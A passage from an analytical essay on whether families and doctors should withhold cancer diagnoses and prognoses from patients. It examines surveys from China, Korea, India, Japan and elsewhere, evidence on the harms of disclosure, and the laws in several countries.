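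Mrs Kim had also been the patient in a case like the son's. Seven years earlier, her children had arranged an operation without telling her that she had cancer. They told her about two years later, and she thought they had done "a good thing" for her. Familists can fairly cite her approval, since she was the one who had not been told. But she gave it after a successful operation for an early cancer, and nobody can ask patients who died uninformed whether they approve.

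On another occasion, a nurse mistakenly told her that a growth on her eyelid was cancer. The distress helped convince her that patients are better off not knowing. The news also led her to start putting her affairs in order, which is one of the main reasons other patients give for wanting to be told.

Frank and colleagues conclude that most of the older Korean Americans were in effect saying that they preferred to give their families control and that doing so expressed their autonomy. If so, Beauchamp would call this delegation and accept it. But the wording is the researchers', and Mrs Kim does not describe authorising her children to keep the secret. She also said that if a doctor told her what disease she had and asked which course she would like, "Then I might have my own preference." Other participants were less confident than she was that their children would look after them, often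 because the children worked full-time or lived far away.

### One hundred Chinese patients

Researchers in mainland China have more often asked patients what they want for themselves. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2023) pooled 22 studies in *Information disclosure to cancer patients in Mainland China* and found that 89.6 per cent of patients wanted to know their diagnosis and 81.8 per cent their prognosis. Among relatives, 50.0 per cent favoured telling the patient the diagnosis and 32.4 per cent the prognosis.

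The relatives' figures are close to the 47 and 35 per cent of Korean Americans in Los Angeles who favoured telling "the patient". One would expect this similarity if many people in Los Angeles had answered as relatives rather than as patients, but it may be a coincidence, since the countries and decades differ.

Suppose that 100 patients each have one relative who decides whether they hear the diagnosis. About 90 of the patients want to know, and 50 of the relatives would withhold it. Even if the 10 patients who do not want to know all have relatives who would withhold it, so do about 40 patients who want to know (the exact minimum is 89.6 + 50.0 − 100, or 39.6). In the worst case, all 50 relatives who would withhold the diagnosis are deciding for patients who want it. So if relatives decide, between about 40 and 50 patients in every 100 do not get a diagnosis they want.

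For the prognosis, 67.6% of relatives do not favour telling the patient. The overlap with the 81.8% is therefore at least about 49% (81.8 + 67.6 − 100) and at most about 68%.

If doctors instead told everyone, about 10 patients would hear a diagnosis they had not wanted and about 18 a prognosis. Leaving the decision about the diagnosis to relatives therefore goes against the wishes of roughly four times as many patients as telling everyone would, even if families guess as accurately as possible. A familist can object that this comparison ignores how bad each mistake is. A family can always tell the patient later, but doctors cannot take back bad news, so an unwanted disclosure might be worse than an unwanted secret. The familist would then have to show that it was about four times worse. Asking each patient could in principle avoid both mistakes.

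The same method gives a rough idea of current practice. Chen and colleagues found that 59.3 per cent of Chinese cancer patients knew their diagnosis, but only 19.9 per cent knew their prognosis. Therefore, at least 30 in 100 patients must have wanted to know their diagnosis but did not, and at least 62 in 100 must have wanted to know their prognosis but did not. Hiding the diagnosis from someone in a cancer ward is much harder than hiding how long she is likely to live.

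### How far to trust the calculation

The minimum of 40 holds however relatives are paired with patients, but it assumes that the patients and relatives in the studies came from similar families. Researchers surveyed the two groups as separate samples, so their families may have differed.

The results also varied widely between studies. For the diagnosis, Hu and colleagues' figure for patients comes from six studies with 1,692 people, and their figure for relatives from five studies with 1,156. I², the estimated share of the variation between studies that chance does not explain, was very high, at about 96 per cent for patients and 97 per cent for relatives. The plausible range is 80.7 to 94.7 per cent for patients who want to know and 32.8 to 67.2 per cent for relatives who favour telling. The minimum of 40 is therefore imprecise, and could be as low as 14 or as high as 62 depending on which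 ends of those ranges one uses. Even 14 in 100 is a lot of people to keep ignorant against their will.

The third weakness is that many of the patients already knew their diagnosis and may have got used to knowing it. The surveys mostly leave out patients whose relatives are keeping the diagnosis secret, because a researcher can hardly ask a woman whether she wants to hear that she has cancer if her family has told her it is an ulcer.

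*To Tell or Not to Tell* (Ghoshal, Salins and colleagues, 2019), an Indian study, partly deals with this problem. The researchers approached new patients at the registration desk of a large cancer hospital, before they had seen a doctor there, and excluded anyone whom a doctor had already counselled about the diagnosis. They questioned 250 patients and 250 relatives, as far as possible from different families. Among the patients, 81.2 per cent wanted full disclosure of the name of the illness, compared with only 34.0 per cent of the relatives. For expected survival, the figures were 72.8 and 8.8 per cent. The gap was therefore at least as wide when no doctor had yet counselled the patients about the diagnosis, although patients sent to a cancer hospital may well have guessed what they had. Some families stopped patients from taking part, and the researchers suspected that these patients were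 the uninformed ones.

The relatives feared that the news would cause stress, depression and loss of hope. Many patients shared this fear, with 32 per cent believing that knowing the name and seriousness of their illness could make its course worse. Since 81.2 per cent wanted the name in full, at least 13 per cent of the patients must have wanted it while believing that it might harm them. Relatives can therefore be right that a patient fears the news but wrong to think that the patient would rather not have it.

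### How families in Jiangsu decide

The relatives whom Hu and colleagues interviewed usually began by judging what the patient could bear, based on health and temperament and sometimes age, education and position. One woman told her husband, a high-school teacher, his diagnosis because he made the family's decisions and the illness was bound to affect his work. A parent told their son, a college student, about his thyroid cancer because surgery could treat it and students look up their symptoms online anyway. Another participant thought that the news would frighten a mother with mild depression too much.

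These considerations are sensible, but they concern what the patient can bear, not what she wants, and a relative can settle them without speaking to her. That may explain much of the wide difference between relatives' answers and patients'.

Families also chose when to tell. Doctors tended to want the patient to know early, such as before an operation, while relatives preferred to wait until the treatment had worked. In one family, the child waited until the mother's symptoms were under control and her mood was steady, then asked whether she could accept it if she might not live long. She joked that otherwise the earth would be unlivable, and her child then told her the diagnosis step by step. Some doctors recommend similar tactful, hypothetical questioning, but here a relative did it and chose the moment.

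If relatives wait for good news before telling a patient the diagnosis, a patient who does badly may never be told. One man did not tell his wife about her cancer while she was stable, because he saw no need to alarm her. When she suddenly got worse, he was even more afraid to tell her, in case the shock made her decline faster. Chen and colleagues likewise found that Chinese patients with late-stage cancer, who have less time to settle their affairs, were less likely to know their diagnosis than those with early-stage cancer.

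An elder, the main carer or whoever paid often made the final decision. This sometimes worked in the patient's favour. In one family, siblings who disagreed about telling their mother deferred to their eldest sister, who decided to tell her. Disputes were hardest when the patient was near death. One participant, whose father had less than three months to live, wanted to tell him and take him home but gave way to a sister who insisted on more treatment. In another family, the children took their father home for the New Year and told him gradually, and he never went back to the hospital.

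Doctors argued for disclosure but mostly accepted the family's choice. When one mother walked into the consulting room and asked what was wrong with her, the doctor immediately called in her relative. Hu and colleagues cite a survey of 190 medical staff in Nanjing, the capital of Jiangsu, in which 70.5 per cent supported telling patients directly and 72.1 per cent left the decision to families. The same people answered both questions, so at least 81 of the 190 must have supported telling patients directly but still left the decision to families.

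Relatives, too, can act against their own view of what is right. *Communication with cancer patients*, a survey in Iran, compared people caring for a relative with cancer and people who were not. Most participants said that patients had a right to know about their illness and that they would want to know if they were ill themselves. But 81 of the 127 carers who answered a further question said nobody had ever talked with their relative about the cancer. Nie's appeal to the Golden Rule would apply to many of these families.

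Relatives sometimes want at least as much openness as doctors provide. In *Truth telling in Taiwanese cancer care*, Tang, Hong and colleagues (2017) surveyed 532 patients, 551 relatives and 127 doctors at five hospitals, using a scale that covers the method of disclosure, emotional support, additional information and the setting. Patients and relatives both scored higher on what they wanted than doctors did on what they provided. The scale measures how people want to hear the truth more than whether they want to hear it, so a relative who opposed telling a dying patient everything could still have scored high.

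### Opinions on the prognosis

*Disclosure of gynecological cancer diagnosis* (Malli, Al-Jifree and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 737 people in Jeddah, Saudi Arabia, from 2019 to 2021, including patients and relatives at a hospital, doctors, and members of the public in shopping malls. Its tables appear to combine patients with relatives, since 74 of the 203 people listed as "cancer patients" are men and the patients had cancers that only women get. The study therefore cannot show whether Saudi patients and their relatives disagree.

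In this combined group, 84.2 per cent thought the doctor should tell the patient her diagnosis, but only 58 per cent thought she should be the first to hear it. 43.1 per cent agreed that a doctor should withhold information if a relative asked, compared with 11.2 per cent of the doctors. At least a quarter of the group must therefore have supported both telling the patient her diagnosis and withholding information at a relative's request.

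Support for disclosing a poor prognosis was much lower, at 36.3 per cent of patients and relatives, 25.3 per cent of the public and 6.7 per cent of doctors. The doctors' figure is hard to take literally, because 94.0 per cent of them would tell a patient that her treatment had failed. The question was about "any possible poor or unfavorable prognosis", and the doctors may have taken it to mean every conceivable bad outcome. Their answers therefore do not show that 93 per cent of them would keep a dying patient from knowing her prognosis.

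Survey results also depend on which answers people can choose. *Disclosure of cancer diagnosis and prognosis*, a survey of 246 members of the Japanese public, offered partial disclosure as an option. While 85.4 per cent wanted full disclosure of a cancer diagnosis, only 32.2 per cent wanted to hear their expected survival immediately and in full. A further 11.4 per cent wanted full disclosure later, 6.4 per cent wanted none, and half wanted partial disclosure, a preference that a yes-or-no question would not have recorded.

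The strongest evidence that some patients would rather not know comes from Kenya. *Prognostic awareness and prognostic information preferences among advanced cancer patients in Kenya* (Elias, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 207 people with stage IV cancer at a hospital in Eldoret, and asked whether they would like to know how long they were likely to live under various treatments. Of the 196 who answered, 67 per cent said no or were not sure. The study counted these two answers together, so some of these patients may have been undecided rather than opposed. It included only people who understood English. Patients who were more educated, older or poorer were more likely to want the information.

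In Eldoret, 33 per cent of patients wanted a figure for their prognosis and many others did not, so a doctor there could not respect patients' wishes by treating them all the same way. Elias and colleagues recommend educating patients about the value of knowing their prognosis. That advice is in tension with the preference-based view, because these patients had already said what they wanted.

Kenya is not representative of Africa, either. *Communication and information needs of patients with cancer in Ghana*, a 2026 review, found that patients there wanted information about their disease, prognosis and treatment. In *Patients’ preferences for delivering bad news in palliative care in Ethiopia*, Ayalew, Mphuthi and Matlhaba (2023) interviewed eight patients who already knew their condition. The patients wanted detail and wanted their families in the room. One explained that a person who knows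 the truth can pray for healing and beg God for mercy, which has little to do with choosing a treatment.

### Knowing and deciding

Patients who want to know everything may still want help deciding. In the Indian study by Ghoshal and colleagues, 87.2 per cent of patients wanted full disclosure of how their illness would progress, but 53.2 per cent said knowing this would not affect later decisions because their family made them all.

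Other patients in India wanted a larger part in decisions. Among people with cancer surveyed at a surgical department in *Desire for Information and Preference for Participation in Treatment Decisions*, about 66 per cent wanted to share treatment decisions with their families, 21 per cent wanted to decide alone, and 13 per cent wanted to leave the decision to relatives. *Asian patients’ perspectives on advance care planning* reviewed seven studies that asked who should mainly decide about future care. In these studies, 51 to 95 per cent of patients named themselves, alone or with relatives or doctors, and 5 to 31 per cent preferred to leave the decision to the family or the doctor.

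These answers give some support to Fan's description of the patient and her relatives deciding as one unit, but much less to the common practice of relatives deciding without her. *Hospice preference of the family decision-makers for cancer patients in China* describes this practice in Shanghai, where doctors have the family choose a "primary decision-maker" to decide and sign for a cancer patient, usually even when she could do so herself.

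The Los Angeles survey may also have overstated support for family authority. Blackhall and colleagues asked whether the decision about life support should be mainly the doctor's, the family's or the patient's, and did not offer a shared decision as an option. Some of the 57 per cent of Korean Americans who chose the family might have preferred to decide together with their relatives.

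## Whether being told the truth harms patients

The son might accept that his mother would want to know and still keep the diagnosis from her, because he fears that the news would take away her hope and make her worse. Researchers have looked for such harm by interviewing patients and relatives, comparing patients who know their diagnosis with those who do not, and running experiments on how doctors give bad news. The comparisons show little or no average harm from knowing the diagnosis, but they are too biased to rule out harm. Studies of suicide give families better reason to fear telling the patient, although suicide is rare.

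### Carers and patients in Tianjin and Beijing

For *The Harms of Family-Oriented Informed Consent in Clinical Practice*, Li, Walker and Nie drew on interviews from late 2018 with 13 patients, 14 relatives and 9 health workers at eight leading hospitals in the two cities. The patients had cancer, kidney failure or other critical or terminal illnesses. Speaking as carers, most participants thought family-oriented consent was better for patients. But most people in all three groups said they would not choose it for themselves as patients.

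They explained the difference by *xinli chengshou nengli*, the mental capacity to bear bad news. Most believed that they had enough of it themselves but that Chinese patients in general did not. Either many of them overrated their own capacity or they underrated other people's, and the patients' experience suggests the second. Twelve of the 13 described fear, shock, stress or anger when they heard their bad news, and three at first refused to accept it, but eight later came to terms with their illness and the need for treatment. The thirteenth, a woman of 74, said she had been too old to fear death, though her daughter remembered her as upset.

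Secrecy harmed some of the patients. A woman of 50 with acute leukaemia believed her husband when he told her that she had "some problems" and that infusions would cure them. Her doctor repeatedly recommended a bone marrow transplant, but she refused it each time as unnecessary. After five courses of treatment and more than a year, she became suspicious, found out how ill she was and accepted the transplant.

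When another woman's leg felt numb after surgery, her family told her she had leaned on it too long and should massage it. When she learned she had cancer, she shouted at her husband for lying. Li and colleagues use the word "abandonment" for what such patients felt, though none of the patients used it themselves.

The third harm was that uninformed patients were less able to look after themselves. One doctor described how patients who knew their illness taught each other about care after an operation, and saw what happened to someone who got an infection after refusing the bland pressure-cooked meals. Patients who do not know their diagnosis can hardly take part in this kind of learning.

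Several participants also told stories of bad news killing or nearly killing people. One man's uncle had stopped eating and could not walk while he thought he had stomach cancer. When he heard it was only gastritis, he said, "I am hungry." His story suggests that fear of cancer can itself make someone very ill. Another participant's grandfather died within a month of coming to Tianjin to see a doctor. This is weaker evidence, because he had lost his appetite before he saw the doctor, and the woman who told the story was a small child at the time. The health workers said that bad news rarely hastened death or led to suicide, although one doctor wondered whether a patient's illness would have progressed more slowly if she had not told him.

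These interviews show how secrecy can hurt patients, but not how often it does. All 13 patients knew their diagnosis by the time of the interview, and it had at first been kept from only three of them. Patients devastated by the news were unlikely to volunteer for a long conversation about it. Nie had also criticized secrecy before the study began.

### Comparing informed and uninformed patients

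Wan, Luo and colleagues (2020), in *The impact on quality of life from informing diagnosis*, pooled 23 studies of 3,322 cancer patients, 18 of them from China. They measured differences in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely patients' scores vary, and a difference of 0.2 is conventionally considered small. Fully informed patients scored 0.12 higher than uninformed ones on overall quality of life (95 per cent confidence interval −0.09 to 0.34) and 0.13 higher on emotional function (−0.20 to 0.47). If the studies were unbiased, these intervals would be consistent with a small average harm at most, though a minority of patients could still do badly.

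Some of the apparent benefits are too large to accept without question. Informed patients scored 2.22 standard deviations higher on vitality, but that figure is based on only 212 people, apparently the participants in three Chinese studies of liver cancer that compared "disclosed nursing" with "concealed nursing". Informed patients in such studies may also have had extra psychological care, which may have helped them more than being told the truth did.

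He, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge of a cancer diagnosis is a protective factor*, followed 12,327 breast cancer patients in Shanghai. Five-year survival was 85 per cent among patients who knew their diagnosis and 73 per cent among those who did not. After adjustment for age, stage, surgery, hospital and year of diagnosis, uninformed patients still died at 1.41 times the rate of informed ones. The title implies that knowledge caused the difference, but there is another explanation.

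### How selective disclosure misleads

Relatives interviewed by Hu and colleagues in Jiangsu first judged what the patient could bear. If families mostly tell stronger, less ill patients, informed patients will do better even if the news affects no one. This is confounding, in which a third factor influences both who knows and who does well.

Suppose a hospital has 100 robust patients, 90 of whom will live for five years, and 100 frail patients, 60 of whom will. Families tell the truth to 80 of the robust patients and 40 of the frail ones. Of the 120 informed patients, 96 survive (72 robust and 24 frail), or 80 per cent. Of the 80 uninformed patients, 54 survive, or 67.5 per cent. This gap is about as wide as the one in Shanghai, even though disclosure had no effect on survival.

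The Shanghai patients who knew their diagnosis were on average four and a half years younger than those who did not, and 32 per cent of them had cancer at the earliest stages, compared with 22 per cent of the others. When He and colleagues matched informed and uninformed patients on the characteristics they had recorded, the gap in five-year survival shrank from 12 percentage points to 5. The researchers had no data on education, income or state of mind, and no details of treatment.

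Confounding probably explains some of the remaining gap too. The gap was between 2 and 5 points among patients whose cancer had a recorded stage, but 16 points among those with no recorded stage, whose illness is hardest to compare. Another 105 patients, whose records did not make clear whether they knew, died at five times the rate of informed patients even after adjustment. Unclear records could not have caused those deaths, so these patients must have been sicker in ways that the adjustment missed.

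Among the matched patients, 700 of the informed had died by the end of the study, compared with 597 of the uninformed. This is consistent with better survival among the informed only if they died later or spent longer in the study, and the article does not explain the discrepancy.

Adjusting for surgical history can also hide a harm of secrecy. If some women refused surgery because they did not know they had cancer, as the woman with leukaemia refused her transplant, comparing only women with the same surgical history leaves out the harm from those refusals.

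In other studies it is unclear which group the confounding favours. Montazeri, Tavoli and colleagues (2009), in *Disclosure of cancer diagnosis and quality of life in cancer patients*, studied 142 people in Tehran. According to Wan and colleagues, 55 of the 74 uninformed patients were illiterate, compared with 23 of the 68 informed ones. Tavoli, Mohagheghi and colleagues (2007), in *Anxiety and depression in patients with gastrointestinal cancer*, looked at distress in what appear to be the same patients, and He and colleagues cite this 2007 study as evidence that those who knew were worse off. The informed patients' better education might have helped them cope, which would make this result more worrying. But they were also eight years younger on average, and younger cancer patients may be more prone to distress.

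### What supports the families' fear

Families have more reason to worry about patients learning their prognosis than their diagnosis. Ozdemir, Chaudhry and colleagues (2022), in *Prognostic awareness and its association with health outcomes*, twice asked 176 Singaporeans in roughly their last year of life whether their treatment would cure their cancer. On scales from 0 to 21, patients who correctly said no both times scored 2.08 points worse for anxiety and 3.87 points worse for depression than patients who said yes both times, differences large enough to matter clinically.

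However, only 22 patients said yes both times, so the estimates are imprecise. Growing weaker may also make a patient both realise that she is dying and become depressed, without the realisation causing the depression. Patients who were unsure both times did not do well either, with worse spiritual well-being (which covers meaning, peace and faith) than patients who wrongly expected a cure.

In an American study of 590 patients with metastatic cancer, those who recalled a doctor giving them an estimate of their life expectancy were not significantly more depressed or anxious than those who did not (van der Velden, Meijers and colleagues, 2020, *The Effect of Prognostic Communication on Patient Outcomes in Palliative Cancer Care*). But the confidence interval for major depression ran from 0.83 to 4.14, so the study does not rule out a large increase.

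The most serious evidence concerns suicide. In Sweden, *Suicide and cardiovascular death after a cancer diagnosis* found that patients' suicide rate was 12.6 times that of people without cancer in the first week after diagnosis, and 3.1 times over the first year. Deaths from heart and circulatory disease were 5.6 times as common in the first week. In Harvard School of Public Health's *Cancer patients at increased risk for suicide, cardiac deaths*, the study's co-author Murray Mittleman attributes the results to the stress of "receiving the news". *Suicide, other externally caused injuries, and cardiovascular disease* (Kurisu, Fujimori and colleagues, 2022) found a similar pattern among 1.07 million Japanese patients, whose suicide rate was 4.4 times that of the general population in the first month but 1.3 times in the second year.

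The timing of the suicides supports the families' view that the news itself can harm patients. If physical decline were the main cause, suicides would probably become more common as the disease advanced, rather than peak right after diagnosis. The heart deaths are harder to interpret, because some people learn that they have cancer only when they are already gravely ill in hospital. Neither study compared patients who knew their diagnosis with patients who did not. Patients who work out the truth alone may be at least as shocked as those who are told, and have no doctor there to help.

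The numbers are also small. The Swedish rate for the first week is about one suicide in every 20,000 patients. In Japan, 660 patients killed themselves within two years, about 300 more than one would expect in the general population. Even if the news caused all the extra deaths and secrecy would have prevented them, doctors would have had to deceive about 3,500 patients to prevent one death. The figures support watching patients closely after the diagnosis more than they support secrecy, especially for patients with metastatic disease, whose suicide rate was more than three times that of the general population. They also fit the exception Nie allows for a patient with a confirmed risk of suicide.

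### What researchers can randomise

A randomised trial would avoid confounding, because chance rather than the family would determine who heard the news. Researchers have run such experiments on how doctors give the news. In a Dutch study that van der Velden and colleagues review, 50 healthy women watched a video of a doctor telling a patient that her cancer was incurable. Their skin conductance, a sign of bodily arousal, rose at this news. It then fell faster in the women whose video showed the doctor offering reassurance, and they also remembered more of what he said.

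Two other experiments tested whether it helps to give patients figures, such as their chance of surviving for two years. Figures did not raise average anxiety among 104 Dutch women, about half of whom had had breast cancer, or among 105 Japanese women who had had surgery for it. The Dutch women who habitually look out for threats reacted worse to the figures than the others. All the women were imagining themselves as the patient in a video, and every version disclosed that the cancer was incurable, so the experiments cannot show whether it would have been better not to tell patients this.

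A trial of whether to tell patients at all is much harder to run. Researchers would have to assign some patients not to be told, and could not properly obtain their consent without revealing that doctors might be hiding something. Patients could also learn the truth from relatives or find out for themselves. Wan and colleagues were willing to include randomised trials but ended up with none. The closest was one of the liver cancer studies, in which the researchers told one group the truth and concealed it from the other, but Wan and colleagues did not class it as randomised.

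A more acceptable design would randomise which patients are encouraged to talk about their prognosis. *Prognostic understanding interventions in patients with advanced cancer* (Dong, Tao and colleagues, 2026) reviews a Taiwanese trial in which nurses assessed whether each patient in one group was ready to discuss the prognosis, then helped those patients talk about it with their families and doctors. Between two and five months before death, the odds that patients understood their prognosis were about twice as high in that group as in the comparison group.

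Researchers could use such a trial to estimate the effect of knowing. Suppose that encouragement raises the share of patients who understand their prognosis from 40 to 55 per cent, and that the average depression score is 0.3 points higher in the encouraged group. If encouragement affects mood only through understanding, the extra 15 per cent of patients account for the whole difference, so understanding raised their scores by an average of 0.3 ÷ 0.15, or 2 points. That assumption is doubtful because a nurse's attention may cheer people up, so nurses would need to give the comparison group as much attention, but on another subject. The trial would also have to be large, since most of the programmes Dong and colleagues reviewed did not improve understanding.

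Researchers could also study hospitals that assign patients to doctors by rota. If some doctors tell patients the truth far more often than others, researchers could compare the two groups of patients, who should otherwise be similar. In either design, measuring patients' mood before the biopsy would help separate the effects of the news from earlier differences.

### What the four views can take from this

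Familists lose most of their argument that secrecy benefits patients, because nobody has shown that it protects them in general. Fan's argument that the family has the authority to decide does not depend on that benefit. He also defends secrecy by arguing that the news isolates a dying patient, but some of the patients in Tianjin and Beijing felt isolated by the silence. In an Australian study that van der Velden and colleagues include, 87 per cent of 126 patients with metastatic cancer said that it would not make them hopeful if a doctor told their family the prognosis first, though Chinese patients might answer differently.

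The universalists' main claim does not depend on these studies either, but the evidence matters when they decide on exceptions. A real danger of suicide is serious harm, but fear and anger that usually pass are not. Universalists should not promise the mother that she will live longer if she knows, because the Shanghai study cannot support that.

Anti-essentialists can point out that Li and colleagues knew of no study directly comparing how well Chinese and Western patients bear bad news, so anyone who says that Chinese patients are too fragile for the truth is guessing. Nie's case against secrecy has a similar weakness, because it relies on harms that researchers have described in interview studies but not counted.

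On the preference-based view, even a perfectly measured average would not settle what to tell the mother. One patient in the Chinese interviews compared doctors who announce a terminal diagnosis to judges passing a death sentence. She wanted to hear the news very slowly, and from her family. Patients who ask for the truth may still find the answer painful. In an Austrian study of 50 people with advanced lung cancer, those who asked for and were told their chances of cure or survival reported more distress than those who had asked not to know, but they were no less satisfied with the conversation.

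## How law, institutions and money shape the practice

In several countries, most doctors have gone from hiding cancer diagnoses to disclosing them, without good evidence on whether the news harms patients. The speed of this change is evidence of how much secrecy depends on culture. Secrecy should fade over generations if it expresses a society's deepest beliefs about families, but it could change within a few years if it depends more on what medical schools teach, who might sue the doctor and who pays the bill.

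### The American reversal

In 1961 the psychiatrist Donald Oken reported that about 90 per cent of the 219 Chicago doctors he had surveyed did not generally tell patients that they had cancer. In 1977 Novack, Plumer and colleagues sent the same questionnaire to the medical staff of a university hospital, and 97 per cent of those who answered preferred to tell patients (*Changes in Physicians' Attitudes Toward Telling the Cancer Patient*, 1979).

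Only 264 of the 699 doctors replied, and supporters of disclosure may have been more likely to respond. But even if every doctor who didn't reply preferred secrecy, about 37 per cent of the staff would still have favoured telling patients, compared with 10 per cent in Oken's survey. Both figures are self-reported, and doctors may have acted differently with patients.

Retirement cannot account for all of the change, so many doctors must have changed their minds in mid-career, unless the two groups of doctors were very different to begin with. If doctors work for about 35 years, a little under half of those practising in 1961 had retired by 1977. Even if every newcomer favoured telling and no older doctor changed her mind, support would have risen only from 10 to about 51 per cent, or somewhat higher if the profession was growing.

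Their earlier secrecy did not reflect what most Americans wanted, either. *The attitude towards disclosure of bad news to cancer patients* (Aljubran, 2010) cites polls that asked whether a person with cancer should be told. The share of the public giving a clear yes was 63 per cent in 1948, 64 per cent in 1955 and 60 per cent in 1962. The public favoured disclosure far more than Oken's doctors did, so secrecy was mainly a custom of the medical profession.

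Several things changed between Oken's survey and Novack's. Aljubran mentions growing optimism about curing some cancers and the movements of the 1960s, when patients, like women and consumers, began to demand rights. He also mentions the Nuremberg trials, which exposed experiments on people without their consent, but those had ended more than a decade before Oken found nearly all his doctors keeping quiet. Li and colleagues point to a series of American court cases in the early 1970s. In the best known, *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), a federal appeals court held that doctors must disclose the risks a reasonable patient would want to know about. According to Saint Joseph's University's *Truth-Telling in Medicine*, the American Medical Association's code contained nothing about dealing honestly with patients until 1980, by which time Novack's doctors already favoured honesty.

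The doctors' explanations do not show which of these mattered most. In both surveys they mainly credited clinical experience, which had apparently taught the earlier group to conceal and the later group to disclose. The doctors of 1977 gave more weight to their medical school and hospital training than the earlier group did. Novack and colleagues concluded that doctors were still acting on "emotion-laden personal conviction" rather than properly designed studies. *The Doctor as Parent, Partner, Provider… or Comrade?*, a review of changes in doctor-patient relations, calls the causes of medical paternalism's decline "notoriously difficult to pin-point".

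### Japan a generation later

*Changes in disclosure of information to cancer patients in a general hospital* (Horikawa, 2000) examined patients' charts at one Japanese hospital. Doctors had told 27 per cent of the 122 cancer patients admitted in 1993 that they had cancer, and 71 per cent of the 137 admitted in 1998. *Changes in the content of information for cancer patients over 17 years* describes a similar change on the gastroenterology ward of Kanazawa University Hospital. In 1988 most doctors there did not reveal even early-stage cancer. By 1996, 70 per cent revealed it, and by 2005 disclosure was almost complete at every stage.

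Beauchamp took Horikawa's figures as a sign that the gap between Japan and the United States had almost closed. However, The Japan Times' *Japan's take on the issue of diagnosis* (2005) reported a health ministry study in which 140 hospitals said they told only 46 per cent of terminally ill patients their true diagnosis, but told nearly all of the families. Horikawa had also found less disclosure to patients with advanced cancer, and only 10 per cent of the 1998 patients had learned that their prognosis was poor.

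*Breaking bad news to cancer patients in palliative care* (Ichikura, Matsuda and colleagues, 2015) compared national surveys of Japanese cancer hospitals from 2006 and 2012. Between the two surveys, doctors became more likely to give bad news at the end of life to the patient and family together, and less likely to give it to the family alone. The questionnaires went to hospital directors, who may not know exactly what happens in every consultation.

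Young Japanese doctors were still deceiving patients during this change. For *Negotiating end-of-life decision making* (2005), Gabbay, Matsumura and colleagues surveyed 244 residents (doctors in postgraduate training) in Japan and 103 in Los Angeles. Of the Japanese residents, 76 per cent had deceived a patient at a family's request at least once, compared with 18 per cent of the Americans. Many in both countries felt guilty about it, and Beauchamp adds that only 5 to 8 per cent of the Japanese were confident that they were handling disclosure in the best way.

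Horikawa attributes the rise in disclosure mainly to the growing importance of informed consent, though the law did little to enforce it. A 1997 amendment to Japan's Medical Care Act told doctors only to try to explain treatment properly and gain the patient's understanding. Most of the Kanazawa doctors were already disclosing early cancer a year earlier. *Cancer Disclosure from Recent Medical Malpractice Cases in Japan* shows that courts had left disclosure largely to the doctor's discretion. In one case, which a Tokyo court decided in 1981, a woman with a brain tumour had left hospital after her operation without an accurate diagnosis, and later died. The government's first guideline on end-of-life decisions, which centres on the patient's self-determination, dates only from 2007. *An exploration of person-centred approach in end-of-life care policies* found that legislation to secure patients'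 autonomy was still largely absent.

### What Chinese law leaves to the doctor

Article 26 of China's Practising Physicians Law of 1998 required doctors to give a truthful account of the illness to the patient or her relatives, while taking care to avoid harmful consequences for the patient, so a doctor could comply by telling only the patient's son.

Article 1219 of the Civil Code, in force since 2021, requires medical staff to explain a patient's illness and treatment to her. Before an operation or other special procedure, they must also explain the risks and alternatives and obtain her clear consent. They turn to her close relatives only if explaining this to her is impossible or "inappropriate". Article 25 of the Physicians Law, which replaced the 1998 law in March 2022, repeats the rule almost word for word.

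Neither law defines "inappropriate", so a doctor who shares the son's fears could call it inappropriate to tell his mother. That standard is much lower than the serious harm that the GMC requires in Britain. On a strict reading, though, the exception covers only the explanation and consent needed for operations and special procedures, so the doctor would still have to tell her what illness she has. Xu and Yuan (2024) note that no provision expressly lets a doctor deceive a patient because her relatives ask.

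Relatives nevertheless sign most of the forms. Li and colleagues cite studies of Chinese hospitals in which relatives signed between 49 and 70 per cent of consent documents, and patients between 23 and 30 per cent. Regulations from 1994 help to explain this, because they required a relative's signature as well as the patient's agreement before an operation. The government brought this rule into line with the Civil Code only in 2022. Signatures do not show what the patient knew, but in another study that Li and colleagues cite, 77 of 124 cancer patients did not know their diagnosis before chemotherapy.

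Xu and Yuan surveyed 368 doctors aged 35 or under between June and September 2022, a few months after the new Physicians Law took effect. Of these, 73.4 per cent would agree to conceal an adult patient's condition if relatives said this was best for the patient, and only 19.8 per cent would refuse outright. These doctors should have been the most likely to resist secrecy, because medical ethics is compulsory in Chinese medical schools and textbooks had taught informed consent since the early 2000s. Participants recruited one another online, so the percentages may not hold for all young Chinese doctors, but they give little reason to expect the practice to end when older doctors retire.

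Fear of disputes is part of the reason doctors inform relatives, who can still complain if the patient dies. Among the doctors who would make sure that relatives knew about a serious illness, 17.8 per cent said their main aim was to avoid being held accountable by relatives later. The share was 31.4 per cent among those who would tell relatives even if the patient objected, but this was only 11 of 35 doctors. Larger groups thought that the family had its own right to know, or that relatives would help the patient decide better. The survey asked only for the primary reason, so fear of disputes may also have influenced some of these doctors.

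Money adds to relatives' influence. Chinese families often pay a substantial part of a hospital bill, and Hu and colleagues found that whoever pays may have the final say. Li and colleagues mention that relatives fear an informed patient will refuse useful treatment to spare the family the expense. A son who keeps his mother uninformed for this reason may be trying to stop her from sacrificing herself, but he also takes from her a choice about her own treatment and her family's savings.

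### Relatives' powers in South Korea and Taiwan

Under South Korean rules on life-sustaining treatment that took effect in February 2018, every patient has a right to know her condition and prognosis and to decide for herself. An adult can register instructions in advance, and a seriously ill patient can draw up a plan with her doctor. Relatives have a role if she is dying, has left neither document and can no longer say what she wants. If at least two of them give consistent accounts of her wishes and two doctors confirm them, the hospital treats those wishes as her own. If nobody knows what she wanted, her spouse, parents and adult children must all agree before doctors withhold or stop treatment such as a ventilator.

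The statute therefore gives relatives no power to decide for a competent patient. In practice, they may still end up deciding for her if they hide her prognosis, because a patient who thinks she is recovering has little reason to write instructions about dying. Without those instructions, the decision passes to her relatives once she is no longer competent.

Taiwan's Patient Right to Autonomy Act, in force since January 2019, requires a hospital to inform the patient, whereas the older Medical Care Act let it inform either the patient or a relative. The hospital may still inform relatives too unless the patient expressly objects, but they may not obstruct the treatment she chooses. She can also refuse life-sustaining treatment in advance for conditions such as terminal illness, permanent vegetative state and very severe dementia. To do so, she must first attend a consultation, where at least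 one close relative normally takes part but has no veto.

Even this act leaves room for family-oriented consent, since a hospital may accept a signature from either the patient or a relative before surgery. A doctor could follow the rule on informing the patient and then have only a relative sign, which would leave the patient's own consent formally unrecorded.

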